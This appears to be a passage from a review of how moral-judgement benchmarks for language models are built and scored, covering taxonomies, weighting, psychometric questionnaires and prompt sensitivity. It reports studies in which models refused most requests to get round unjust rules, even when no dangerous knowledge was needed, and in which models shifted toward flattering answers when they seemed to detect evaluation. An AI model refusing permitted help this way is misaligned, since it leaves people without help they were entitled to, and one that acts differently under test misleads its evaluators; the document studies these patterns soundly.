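The MoralChoice dataset draws on ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, according to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). Gert's rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving people of freedom or pleasure, deceiving and cheating, and they require people to keep promises, obey the law and do their duty. The philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 list of duties includes gratitude, making amends and self-improvement, none of which has its own rule in Gert's.

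The table shows where six acts in the block of flats would fall on four of these maps.

| Act | Moral Foundations Theory | Morality as cooperation | Turiel's moral domain | Gert's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoving a neighbour on the stairs | Yes (care) | No type of its own | Yes | Yes (do not cause pain) |
| Turning away a homeless brother | No foundation of its own | Yes (family) | Yes, if it harms him | Only if there is a duty to take him in |
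| Lying to a neighbour about a leak | No foundation of its own | No type of its own | Yes, if it harms her | Yes (do not deceive) |
| Taking a bicycle from the hall | No foundation of its own | Yes (property) | Yes | Through other rules, such as obeying the law |
| Propping up a table with a holy book | Yes (sanctity) | No | Only if it hurts someone | No |
| Wearing pyjamas to the residents' meeting | Perhaps (authority) | Perhaps (respect) | No | No |

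An act that has no heading of its own can still fit under another. A supporter of Moral Foundations Theory could classify the case of the homeless brother under care or loyalty. But designers who write a fixed number of items for each heading will probably write few about brothers, and nobody who checks the test against the same list of headings will notice.

The psychologists' maps, like surveys of moral opinion, describe what people care about, but that doesn't settle what a test should contain. If the smell of a foreign family's cooking disgusts many residents, a complete description of their moral psychology has to include that disgust, but a moral test should not mark the cooking as wrong.

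### What researchers test often and seldom

A survey of 69 papers by Snoswell and colleagues shows what the tests cover. They searched for papers from 2020 to mid-2025, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They classified the papers by dataset (the cases a model receives), behaviour examined (such as giving a verdict or a reason) and metric (how researchers score the behaviour). The table shows the number of papers in each category, and one paper can count in several categories.

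| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Fixed cases (66), complex scenarios (53), artificial dilemmas (37) | Cases from real life (14), any format other than text (5), interactive scenarios (2) |
| Behaviours | Verdicts (68), justifications (33) | Adopting a different moral outlook on request (13), recognising that information is missing (3) |
| Metrics | Agreement with a reference answer (52), analysis of errors (33) | Reasonableness of verdicts (10), comparison with human answers in a "moral Turing test" (7) |

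Most of these papers therefore test a model as an adviser that receives a tidy written question and returns a verdict. All but eight use problems that a person would face, so few cover situations peculiar to AI systems, such as a building-management agent overhearing on the intercom that a tenant is hiding her sister from a violent husband. None of the papers investigated whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

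The survey also shows how loosely designers use moral frameworks. Of the 69 papers, 49 structured their datasets around an ethical or conceptual framework. Nine of these used Moral Foundations Theory, the most common choice. Another 14 papers used no framework, so their designers had nothing to check coverage against.

A count of papers is a rough measure of coverage, because a study with eight medical scenarios counts as much as one with over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. Snoswell and colleagues also excluded some papers that dealt narrowly with alignment or with moral and cultural identity, which may make cultural coverage look thinner than it was. They estimate that the literature was doubling about every 14 months, so their search, which ended in July 2025, misses many newer tests, including MoReBench.

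### Caring about fairness and knowing what is fair

Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers mostly test moral values, meaning broad priorities such as fairness, and neglect moral norms, the principles that turn those priorities into a judgement about a case. A list of topics would not reveal this gap.

Suppose the lift in a block of flats needs £12,000 of repairs, and all twelve households want to divide the cost fairly. Equal shares would be £1,000 each, but the ground-floor residents, who never use the lift, want everyone to pay according to use, and a pensioner on the top floor wants everyone to pay according to income. If a model rates fairness as extremely important, that rating doesn't show how much it would say the pensioner should pay.

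Kierans and colleagues define the two tasks formally. In the value problem, a model gets a moral question *q* and must predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the probability of each judgement *j* in a population π. In the norm problem, it gets the question and a moral theory *T*, and must produce a judgement and a justification *r* that validly derives the judgement from *T*'s principles and the relevant facts. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. A model might correctly predict that 60% of residents favour equal shares but be unable to justify any division, or correctly derive payment by income from a theory that most residents reject.

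They mainly object that researchers use tests of values to support claims about norms. They cite the LLM Ethics Benchmark, whose designers count applying principles as part of moral reasoning. However, the designers score models by patterns in the moral foundations. A high score on care shows that a model treats harm as important, but not whether it could work out what a utilitarian or a Kantian would conclude about a particular harm.

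Kierans and colleagues claim in their subtitle that evaluations "miss half of the picture", which is hard to establish from the nine benchmarks they chose as representative. Researchers have covered norms, though thinly. In the larger survey, 27 of 69 papers assessed the quality of moral reasoning, often with superficial checks.

A test of norms would not be enough by itself either. A model that validly derives a monstrous conclusion from a monstrous theory still solves the norm problem as defined. The designers would also need to choose one version of each theory, because act utilitarians and rule utilitarians can disagree about the same case. Kierans and colleagues accept that no shared dataset of this kind exists. They want experts from several traditions to build one, and researchers to report results for values and norms separately.

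### Translating the items is not enough

In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and Alves (2025) say that a major shortcoming of current benchmarks is that they concentrate on English. Their dataset has 3,000 tweets in Portuguese, Italian, Persian and English, each labelled for hate speech and for the moral concern it expresses. They scored models by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. The best score for detecting hate speech was 0.836, but scores for identifying the moral concern were below 0.35. The dataset adds languages but covers a narrow range of morality, since people do most of their moral thinking outside Twitter.

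A cheaper approach is to translate an English benchmark. *MET* (2026) criticises existing multilingual tests for doing this without adapting culture-specific items. For example, an American test may label it "wrong" for a diner to leave no tip. Even if the item is translated perfectly into Japanese, that label is false in Japan, where people do not usually tip. Translation also cannot add situations that the English-speaking designers never thought of, such as a doctor in the capital deciding what she owes to the village that paid for her schooling. *MET* therefore introduces MCLASH, a benchmark meant to capture local intuitions and social norms.

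Results in English are a poor guide to a model's moral judgements in other languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models on four benchmarks in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that their judgements differed substantially between languages. The differences are hard to defend as adaptation to local opinion, because the models' reasoning varied much less between languages than their judgements did, and it only partly matched the norms of the communities that speak them.

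### How the weights decide the winner

A test can include every important concern and still give some of them too much weight. Suppose a benchmark covers harm, honesty and special obligations (duties to particular people, such as relatives, friends and clients). Model A scores 90, 60 and 50 on the three categories, and Model B scores 75 on each.

| Weights for harm, honesty and special obligations | Model A | Model B |
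|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 76 | 75 |
| Equal | 66.7 | 75 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 60 | 75 |

The models' answers don't change from row to row, but A wins in the first row and loses in the others. If harm has weight *w* and the other two categories share the rest equally, A's total is 90*w* + 55(1 − *w*), or 55 + 35*w*. This exceeds 75 only if *w* is greater than 4/7, about 57%. If 60 of a test's 100 items concern harm, designers who report the percentage correct give harm a weight of 60%, perhaps without noticing.

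Even with equal weights, how much each part of the moral domain counts depends on how designers divide it. Suppose they split harm into physical, emotional and financial harm, and A scores 90 on each. A's average across the five categories is then (90 + 90 + 90 + 60 + 50)/5 = 76, so A is ahead again. Similarly, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality in a Moral Foundations test raises its share of the score from a fifth to a third.

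*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 500 items from each of four parts of ETHICS: commonsense morality, deontology, justice and virtue ethics. It does so partly so that the result doesn't depend on a single moral framework. Equal numbers prevent any of the four from dominating, but they also give virtue ethics as much weight as all of commonsense morality, and the selection leaves out utilitarianism.

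Trolley problems are the clearest example of overrepresentation. In the survey, 17 papers used simple trolley problems, and the dataset with over 97,000 variants was far larger than most. Such variants can show how a model's answers change with the number or age of the victims. But they all involve choosing who dies, usually among strangers and with outcomes known in advance, so after thousands of them, another adds almost nothing to coverage of the moral domain.

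Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The most common dilemmas were about relational obligations, which are what people owe one another because of their relationship. A designer who weighted the test to match this forum would increase the share of special obligations, which favours Model B.

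Frequency is a reasonable starting point for weighting moral questions, but the weights should also reflect how much harm a wrong answer could do. People post on an online forum about disputes that seem arguable, so few posts will ask whether to poison a neighbour. A model that got that question wrong would be far more dangerous than one that misjudged a hundred quarrels over wedding invitations. The right mix also depends on what the test is for. Designers testing an agent that manages flats could sample the situations that property managers meet, but no such population of situations exists for testing moral competence in general.

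Designers can show how much a ranking depends on the category weights by publishing the score for each category and the range of weights over which the ranking holds. For example, reporting that Model A leads only if harm counts for more than 57% of the total weight is more informative than reporting that it leads by one point. If one model is ahead in every category, it leads under any weights.

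### Counting manners and obedience as morality

People enforce manners, laws and house rules in much the same language as morality, so non-moral items easily get into moral tests. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* groups Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and Delphi as work that formalises "social and moral norm reasoning". Such data can teach a model what people expect of one another, but readers cannot tell from a single score whether a model condones cruelty or just approves of wearing pyjamas to meetings. Designers should remove non-moral items instead of reweighting them.

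One way to distinguish moral items from conventional ones, based on Turiel's work, is to ask whether the act would still be wrong if the person in charge had allowed it. The chair of a residents' meeting can make it acceptable to wear pyjamas, but not to shove a neighbour down the stairs. This check does not settle every case. Wearing a clown costume to a funeral, for example, breaks a convention but also hurts the mourners. And someone who thinks that disrespect for elders or sacred objects is wrong in itself will reject a test that treats it as a matter of manners. Designers who cannot settle the question can score the disputed items separately.

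An item about pyjamas would belong in a test of what Lazar calls normative competence, which includes responding to social norms. Including it becomes a flaw if the designers report the result as moral competence.

Law is harder to classify. Gert counts obeying the law among his moral rules but allows justified exceptions. An answer key that marks every illegal act as wrong has no such exceptions, so it would mark hiding refugees from a murderous regime as wrong.

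Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models distinguish between rules that deserve compliance and rules that do not. Each of their 1,290 cases is a request for help in evading a rule. In the control cases the rule is just, so the model should refuse. The other cases involve what the study calls defeated rules, which fall into four groups:

- The authority is illegitimate, as when a journalist wants to get round the censorship of an authoritarian government.
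- The content is unjust or absurd.
- The rule is sound but the authority applies it unfairly, for example by changing it retroactively.
- The user has a compelling reason for an exception, such as an emergency.

The rules come from 19 types of authority, including governments, employers, landlords, schools and families. A language model wrote the cases, and an automated check removed those in which a moderate, impartial person might defend the rule. GPT-5.4 then classified the responses of 18 configurations from seven model families. In a sample of 200, two human reviewers agreed closely with its judgements of whether a response helped the user.

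Models helped with 24.6% of requests about defeated rules and 4.2% of those about just rules. They refused the other 75.4% of requests about defeated rules, even though they often discussed whether the rule deserved compliance. They still refused 59.6% of those requests when helping required no dangerous knowledge.

A test that includes only just rules and scores refusal as correct equates obedience with morality. On these figures, the models would average about 96% on such a test. If designers added an equal number of defeated rules and scored helping as correct in those cases, the average would fall to about 60%, only ten points above a model that refuses everything.

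Some of the refusals may be defensible. Pattison and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it offers sympathy and lawful alternatives but no help with evasion, yet a tenant with an unfair landlord might do better by going to a tribunal than by evading a rule. Lazar writes in his essay that the cases involved no prospect of harm if the model helped, but the study's check flagged 57.4% of the defeated-rule cases as requiring knowledge that could be dangerous. GPT-5.4 also classified about 70% of the unhelpful responses as citing some independent harm. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is an overestimate, but if it were accurate, "blind" would describe at most about 30% of those responses.

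The choice of metric also affects which models look discerning. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about defeated rules and 33.5% of those about just ones, and Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive rather than more discriminating. Yet the difference between its two rates, 24.5 percentage points, is larger than the average of about 20. The ratio supports their conclusion better, because Grok 4 was only 1.7 times as likely to help with a defeated rule as with a just one, compared with about six times across all the models.

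### Sampling from a grid

Pattison and colleagues created the cases in *Blind Refusal* by crossing reasons for breaking a rule with types of authority. The advantage of such a grid over collecting whatever scenarios are at hand is that designers have to write about combinations they would not have thought of, such as an unfairly applied rule in a trade union, and anyone can see which cells are empty. But a grid does not guarantee equal weights. The filled cells here contain between 5 and 53 cases, so some combinations affect the overall refusal rate about ten times as much as others.

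Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used a more even grid for MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 short scenarios on which they tested whether distracting text changes the moral features that models identify. They built it in four steps:

1. They took the five original moral foundations and gave each a good and a bad pole, such as loyalty and betrayal, which makes ten poles.
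2. They used each pole alone and in every pairing with a pole from a different foundation. Ten poles form 45 pairs, five of which join the two poles of one foundation, so 40 pairs remain and the total is 50 combinations.
3. They crossed these with four social domains: interpersonal, professional, societal, and relations with outsiders. This gives 200 cells.
4. They had GPT-5.4 write 4,532 scenarios, rejected 318 and selected about five for each cell.

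Using the five foundations as rows assumes that they cover morality. Sanctity appears in 18 of the 50 combinations, while property, honesty and duties to kin have no row. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is contested and Western, and say that they use it only as a scaffold for sampling, without endorsing its psychology. This answers the objection that the theory may be false, but the foundations still determine which cases are sampled. Their claim that the design provides evidence of general moral competence therefore holds only to the extent that the foundations and the four domains cover morality.

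Giving every cell the same number of scenarios also treats every combination as equally important. Sanctity in professional life gets as many scenarios as harm between friends, which most people encounter far more often. Some cells are also hard to fill, and four of them, mostly involving sanctity, had only three or four usable scenarios.

How the cells are filled can narrow the test further. Kilov and colleagues scored scenarios with a dictionary of words that people associate with each foundation, rejected those with too little moral vocabulary, and gave priority to the clearest examples. But people can describe a betrayal without using these words: "I read my business partner's post on Monday. On Tuesday I had lunch with her biggest client." A model that relied on words like "betrayed" would do well on the selected scenarios but might fail to recognise this betrayal.

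Designers could find out how much their choice of taxonomy matters by replacing the five moral foundations with Curry's seven types of cooperation, writing new scenarios by the same procedure and testing the same models. If the models came out in a different order, the original ranking would depend on the taxonomy, and the designers would have to defend their choice before they could say which model was better at ethics.

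## Do moral questionnaires made for people work on language models?

Benchmark designers who distrust newly written items can borrow questionnaires that psychologists have already tested on thousands of people. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin suggest the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which was validated beyond rich Western countries. But all of the validation evidence concerns how people answer. For example, people who rate one item about loyalty highly tend to rate the others highly too. A language model's answers may not correlate in the same way, or for the same reason.

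### How the borrowed tests work

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items, six for each of five moral foundations. In the first half, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to their judgments of right and wrong. In the second half, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." Researchers turn the ratings into a score from 0 to 5 for each foundation, as *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) explains. The newer MFQ-2 has 36 items and six foundations. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) used it to compare four models in eight languages.

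Psychologists designed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to measure which moral concerns people endorse, and liberals, conservatives and libertarians get different scores. The questionnaire has no correct answers, so even if it worked perfectly on language models, its scores would describe their moral outlook, not their moral competence.

The Moral Foundations Vignettes replace abstract statements with short scenes, and people rate how wrong the act in each scene is. Each moral violation is meant to breach only one foundation. For loyalty, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The set also includes harmless breaches of convention for comparison, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

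The Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s, treats some answers as better than others. It draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment to following social rules to applying general principles. People read a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and rank the four most important considerations from a list of twelve. The top choice earns 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1. The P-score is the percentage of these points that go to principled considerations. Someone who ranks principled considerations first and third on every dilemma gets (4 + 2)/10, or 60%, whether or not they would steal the drug.

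### When do the same scores mean the same thing?

Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same construct in the same way in two populations. If a person and a model care equally about fairness, they should on average give the same answer to each fairness item. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe the answer to one item with an equation:

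X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer, ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, and ε is random error. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one point. The intercept α is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the trait.

Suppose α = 1 and λ = 0.8 for people on an invented item about helping injured animals. Someone with a care level of 3 would answer 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 on average. Now suppose a model has the same care level but tends to agree with any statement, which raises its α to 2 and its average answer to 4.4. A researcher who uses the α and λ for people will infer a care level of (4.4 − 1)/0.8 = 4.25 and report that the model cares more than the person.

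Researchers test invariance in steps, each stricter than the last:

| Step | What must match between people and models | What a match allows |
|---|---|---|
| Same factors | The items fall into the same groups, so that care items go with care items | Using the same names for the scores |
| Same loadings (λ) | A change in the trait moves each answer by the same amount | Comparing how scores relate to other things, such as advice |
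| Same intercepts (α) | Equal levels of the trait produce equal average answers | Comparing average scores |

A headline that a model is "more caring than the average American" therefore needs all three steps. Researchers usually check them with confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the equation to both groups and see whether the fit gets much worse when the groups have to share the same parameter values.

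Average scores similar to people's don't show that a questionnaire works on language models. Sühr and colleagues point out that when agreeing raises the score on some items and lowers it on others, a model that always picks the same option ends up near the middle of the scale, where many human averages also lie.

Comparisons between two models also need measurement invariance. For example, a chatbot trained not to express national pride will give some loyalty items lower ratings than other models do, even if it judges betrayals exactly as they do.

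### What counts as a population of models?

Factor analysis requires a sample of respondents who differ from one another. With people, it is obvious who the respondents are. With language models, researchers have used three kinds of sample:

- Separate models, each counted as one respondent. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them derived from a few originals, so the sample is more like 4,500 members of a few large families.
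- Repeated runs of one model, each counted as a respondent. The runs differ because of randomness in how the model selects words, and sometimes because the researchers shuffle the items.
- Personas, where the researchers tell one model to answer as many different people. The differences then come from the descriptions and from how the model portrays such people.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 263 Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer questionnaires about work as those employees, then compared the results with the employees' own answers. The models reproduced the direction of many relationships in the human data, but their answers varied less within each questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for people. For 10 of the 37 models, the factor structure on a scale of work engagement was no closer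 to the human one than shuffling the items could produce. The results show that plausible individual answers can add up to the wrong structure, although these questionnaires were not about morality.

### First results, on models from 2023 and 2024

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave the MFQ and 68 of the vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024). Both models are now several generations old, so the results are dated, but the method is still instructive. Each model answered both tests in one conversation, 100 times in each order. The researchers treated every run as a separate participant and kept 158 valid runs of Claude 2.1 and 189 of GPT-4. They dropped Gemini Pro and Llama 2 because neither produced usable answers.

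They first measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to items about the same foundation rise and fall together. Researchers often treat 0.7 as acceptable.

| Average alpha | MFQ | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models' consistency was comparable to people's. That conclusion is fair for GPT-4, but Claude's score of 0.46 on the MFQ is poor, and averaging it with the vignette score hides that.

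MFQ scores predicted the vignette ratings less well for the two models than for people in an earlier study. In people, the scores explained 17% to 38% of the variance in ratings, and those who valued a foundation more also judged violations of it more harshly. In the models, the scores explained 0.8% to 10%. Most of the links that did appear were between a score on one foundation and ratings for violations of another. For example, Claude's purity score predicted its ratings for every type of violation, which looks more like a general tendency to give high numbers than a concern for purity.

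Nunes and colleagues call the models hypocrites, but their statistic, R², does not test for hypocrisy as they define it. Their example of a hypocrite is someone who rates fairness as highly relevant and then finds nothing wrong with cheating in an exam. A model that rated fairness at 5 and called cheating "extremely wrong" in every run would be coherent, yet the MFQ would explain none of the variance in its ratings because the ratings would not vary. R² is informative about people because people hold different values. If one person took both tests 189 times, small day-to-day changes in their answers might not match across the tests either. The result is good evidence that repeated runs do not behave like a sample of people, but much weaker evidence that either model contradicted itself.

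MINT Lab reports on a study by Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), who gave the Defining Issues Test to models in six languages. In English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, GPT-4's P-scores were comparable to those of graduate students, but ChatGPT and Llama 2 did no better than chance in Hindi. A bilingual person would not drop several stages of moral development by switching languages, so the Hindi scores probably reflect weak Hindi. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because the test supplies the considerations and respondents only have to pick the principled ones. Psychologists can argue that people rarely prefer a principle they don't understand, but a model might pick one because it resembles the conclusion of a philosophy essay.

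MoralBench turns Moral Foundations items into two tasks: agreeing or disagreeing with a moral statement, and choosing the more moral of two statements. According to MINT Lab, models that did well on the first task often struggled with the second, which suggests that they recognised moral keywords without understanding much. Another possible explanation is that the models agree with nearly any statement, which would raise their scores on the first task if most of the statements deserve agreement but wouldn't help them choose between two statements.

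### Later studies with more models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues avoided the problem with repeated runs by treating 17 separate models as the respondents. They gave the models the MFQ, a questionnaire on sexism and a questionnaire on racism. When the items were reworded, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many of the models' answers.

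Jung and colleagues also found some of the relationships between tests that psychologists would expect. For example, models that scored higher on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need protection (a rank correlation of 0.43). This is convergent evidence, but with 17 models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

Jung and colleagues tested whether MFQ scores matched the advice models gave on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the relevant foundation. Correlations between test scores and behaviour in the matching tasks were either negative or weakly positive. The sample was again small, and errors in GPT-4o's judgements will weaken any real correlation. Still, the result matches the gap that Nunes and colleagues found between the values models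 endorsed and their judgements of cases. This study also used newer models and did not treat repeated runs of a model as separate participants.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), suggests why models can look consistent without having the trait being measured. They gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks on personality and attitudes to risk. Some personality items point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree more with the first kind tend to agree less with the second, with a correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism. Across the models the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other.

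Under their measurement model, this response bias accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents, where r is the correlation. For neuroticism, the share was 9% in people and 84% in the models. Across all five personality traits, it ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in the models. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, but still stronger than in the average person.

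When nearly all the items in a test pointed in the same direction, the models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96. When the two directions were balanced, consistency fell to around zero. Meyer and colleagues did not test moral questionnaires, but all 30 scored items in the MFQ point in the same direction, since a higher rating always means more concern. A high alpha on the MFQ therefore cannot show whether a model is responding to loyalty or just tends to give high ratings.

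*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50 models' responses to 45 questionnaires. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores, although the questionnaires covered topics as different as empathy, values and well-being. Models at one end of this component were more willing to endorse statements about inner experience, while those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Human ratings of the items explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component. Still, if two models score differently on an empathy questionnaire, the difference may come mostly from how each model describes itself.

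Other studies reach more favourable conclusions. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports that factor loadings exceeded the usual threshold of 0.50 in GPT-4o, Llama 3 and people. This supports a link between the items and some factor in each group, but it doesn't establish invariance, because loadings of 0.55 in a model and 0.95 in people would both pass. *MindShift* (2025) calls the MMPI, a long-established personality inventory, valid for large models. When the researchers wrote a trait into the prompt, scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. This shows that models can portray a trait on request, but it doesn't show what their ordinary scores measure.

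### Memorised items and good impressions

The MFQ and its scoring key have been online for years, alongside many papers that report how people answer it. A model could therefore reproduce a typical human profile from memory. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested for memorisation by asking models to recite their questionnaire items word for word. The models recalled at most 4.7% of the items, and recall was unrelated to how closely their answers resembled people's. But those items were in Lithuanian, and English-trained models have probably seen the MFQ far more often.

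The rewording test by Jung and colleagues is more relevant. The models' answers mostly stayed the same when the items were given new, unpublished wording, so rote recall is an unlikely explanation for most of them. The models could still have recognised the topic and reproduced what psychologists have written about it. Researchers could reduce that risk by writing new items for each foundation, but they would have to repeat the validation on people.

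Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is harder to remove. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models' personality scores moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more items. The shift was larger in more capable models and seemed to depend on whether they detected that they were being evaluated.

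Balancing the direction of the items exposes yes-saying, but not the tendency to give socially desirable answers. A model that gives whichever answer looks good, whether strategically or because training favoured likeable answers, will agree that kindness matters and disagree that cruelty is harmless. Researchers can at least ask about neutral traits on a personality test, but on a moral test the socially desirable answer is usually also the morally acceptable one.

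### The case for adapting these tests

Defenders can say that critics hold models to a standard that human surveys also fail. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that some researchers regard strict invariance as too restrictive. It is based on a human index of how much people value personal freedom, and that index does not have full invariance across countries either. This is a reasonable objection to requiring identical intercepts before making any comparison. It is less persuasive when models fail the first step, which is to show the same groups of items as people do. Earlier studies reviewed in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* found that models' answers to Big Five questionnaires did not fall into the five groups found in people, even when alpha seemed acceptable.

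Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin defend the MFQ by comparing it with ETHICS, and their argument has some force. Psychologists have checked that the MFQ's scores relate to politics, to judgements of concrete cases and to choices in dilemmas, but the utilitarianism items in ETHICS had no comparable evidence for any population. A designer who starts from the MFQ at least gets definitions, items that people understand and predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Nunes, Jung and their colleagues could run their studies only because the theory behind the MFQ made such predictions.

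Researchers could also build new norms, meaning reference scores from a large sample of models. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a survey of six moral dimensions with data from 90,802 people in 48 countries, and collecting answers from hundreds of models would be much cheaper. But the norms would only show how a model compares with other models. A chatbot might score higher on loyalty than 70% of them mostly because it is more likely to agree with any statement. Researchers would first have to establish what the items measure, and new releases would soon make the norms out of date.

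Meyer and colleagues suggest an easy first fix, reversing the answer scale for half the items so that a preference for high numbers cancels out, but they have not yet tested it. Sühr and colleagues would go further and replace human traits with dimensions on which models actually differ.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, tell a model to play different characters and measure how much its scores on the existing Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) vary between characters and within each one. This method doesn't assume that the MFQ measures traits of the model itself, such as loyalty. However, the results then describe how the model plays roles, and a model whose answers change a great deal between characters may simply be good at acting.

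## How much of a score comes from wording, format and chance?

A model that tends to agree with any statement can get a high score for loyalty without responding to loyalty. The order and labels of the options and the position of the instructions can also change a model's answers to moral questions, although none of these has moral content. The resulting differences in scores are construct-irrelevant variance.

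Chance affects scores, as wording and format do. Suppose a model would match the answer key on 85% of all possible items of a certain kind. On 100 randomly chosen items, it will usually score between 78 and 92. Most models also generate their words partly at random, so a second run of the same 100 items may give a different score. Designers can reduce both kinds of chance variation with more items and more runs. But more runs don't reduce the effect of wording, because each run uses the same wording.

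### Option labels and unbalanced scenarios

Takemoto asked language models to choose between two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", of car crashes from the Moral Machine Experiment. Takemoto reported that most models, like people, preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment on 50,000 scenarios with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and got nearly identical results. When they relabelled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's valid answers were "(B)", regardless of who would die, and its apparent moral preferences almost completely reversed.

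A model that always picks the second option can appear to have moral preferences. Oh and Demberg traced this to the way Takemoto's code generated the scenarios. In about three-quarters of the scenarios relevant to each comparison, Case 1 spared the larger group, pets rather than humans, and old people rather than young ones. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour larger groups, pets and the elderly.

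They rewrote the code so that each kind of victim was equally likely to come first or second. Some models then showed almost no preference on many dimensions. Larger models, including GPT-4, still had fairly consistent preferences, though often not the ones Takemoto had reported. The table shows how often four models changed their answers when only the form of the prompt changed.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
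|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels become (A) and (B) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two labels swap places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two scenarios swap places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| The instruction becomes a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

Oh and Demberg let the models choose words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Their standard for a robust model, 0% throughout, is therefore too strict, but chance can hardly explain a figure of 78%. All four models are more than two years old. They did much better on scenarios without a dilemma, where their accuracy stayed high across prompts, so the results mainly cast doubt on scores for hard choices.

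### Doing nothing and saying no

Balancing the options is harder when one of them is to do nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They either gave advice or answered as if they were a participant. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In the other moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, a preference psychologists call omission bias, and did so more than people.

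If every question asks "Should I do this?", a preference for inaction can't be distinguished from a habit of saying no. A second, preregistered study with 490 people varied the phrasing and found both. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their advice about the same physical action changed with the phrasing. People did not share this habit, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

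Designers can measure a model's lean towards inaction separately from its lean towards answering "no" by phrasing the same question in opposite ways. Suppose a nurse has seen a colleague make a dangerous mistake. When the question is "Should I report her?", the model answers "yes" in 30% of runs. When the question is "Should I keep quiet about it?", it answers "no", which also means reporting, in 50% of runs. The average reporting rate is 40%, ten points below an even split, and those ten points measure the lean towards inaction. Half of the 20-point gap between the phrasings, also ten points, measures the lean towards "no". If designers used only the first phrasing, they would mistake the combined effect for a 20-point lean towards inaction.

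Only the second tendency is plainly irrelevant to morality, although Cheung and colleagues call both biases. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they will often prefer inaction for that moral reason. A designer who removed all omission bias from a score would therefore be siding with consequentialists.

### The same quarrel in the third person

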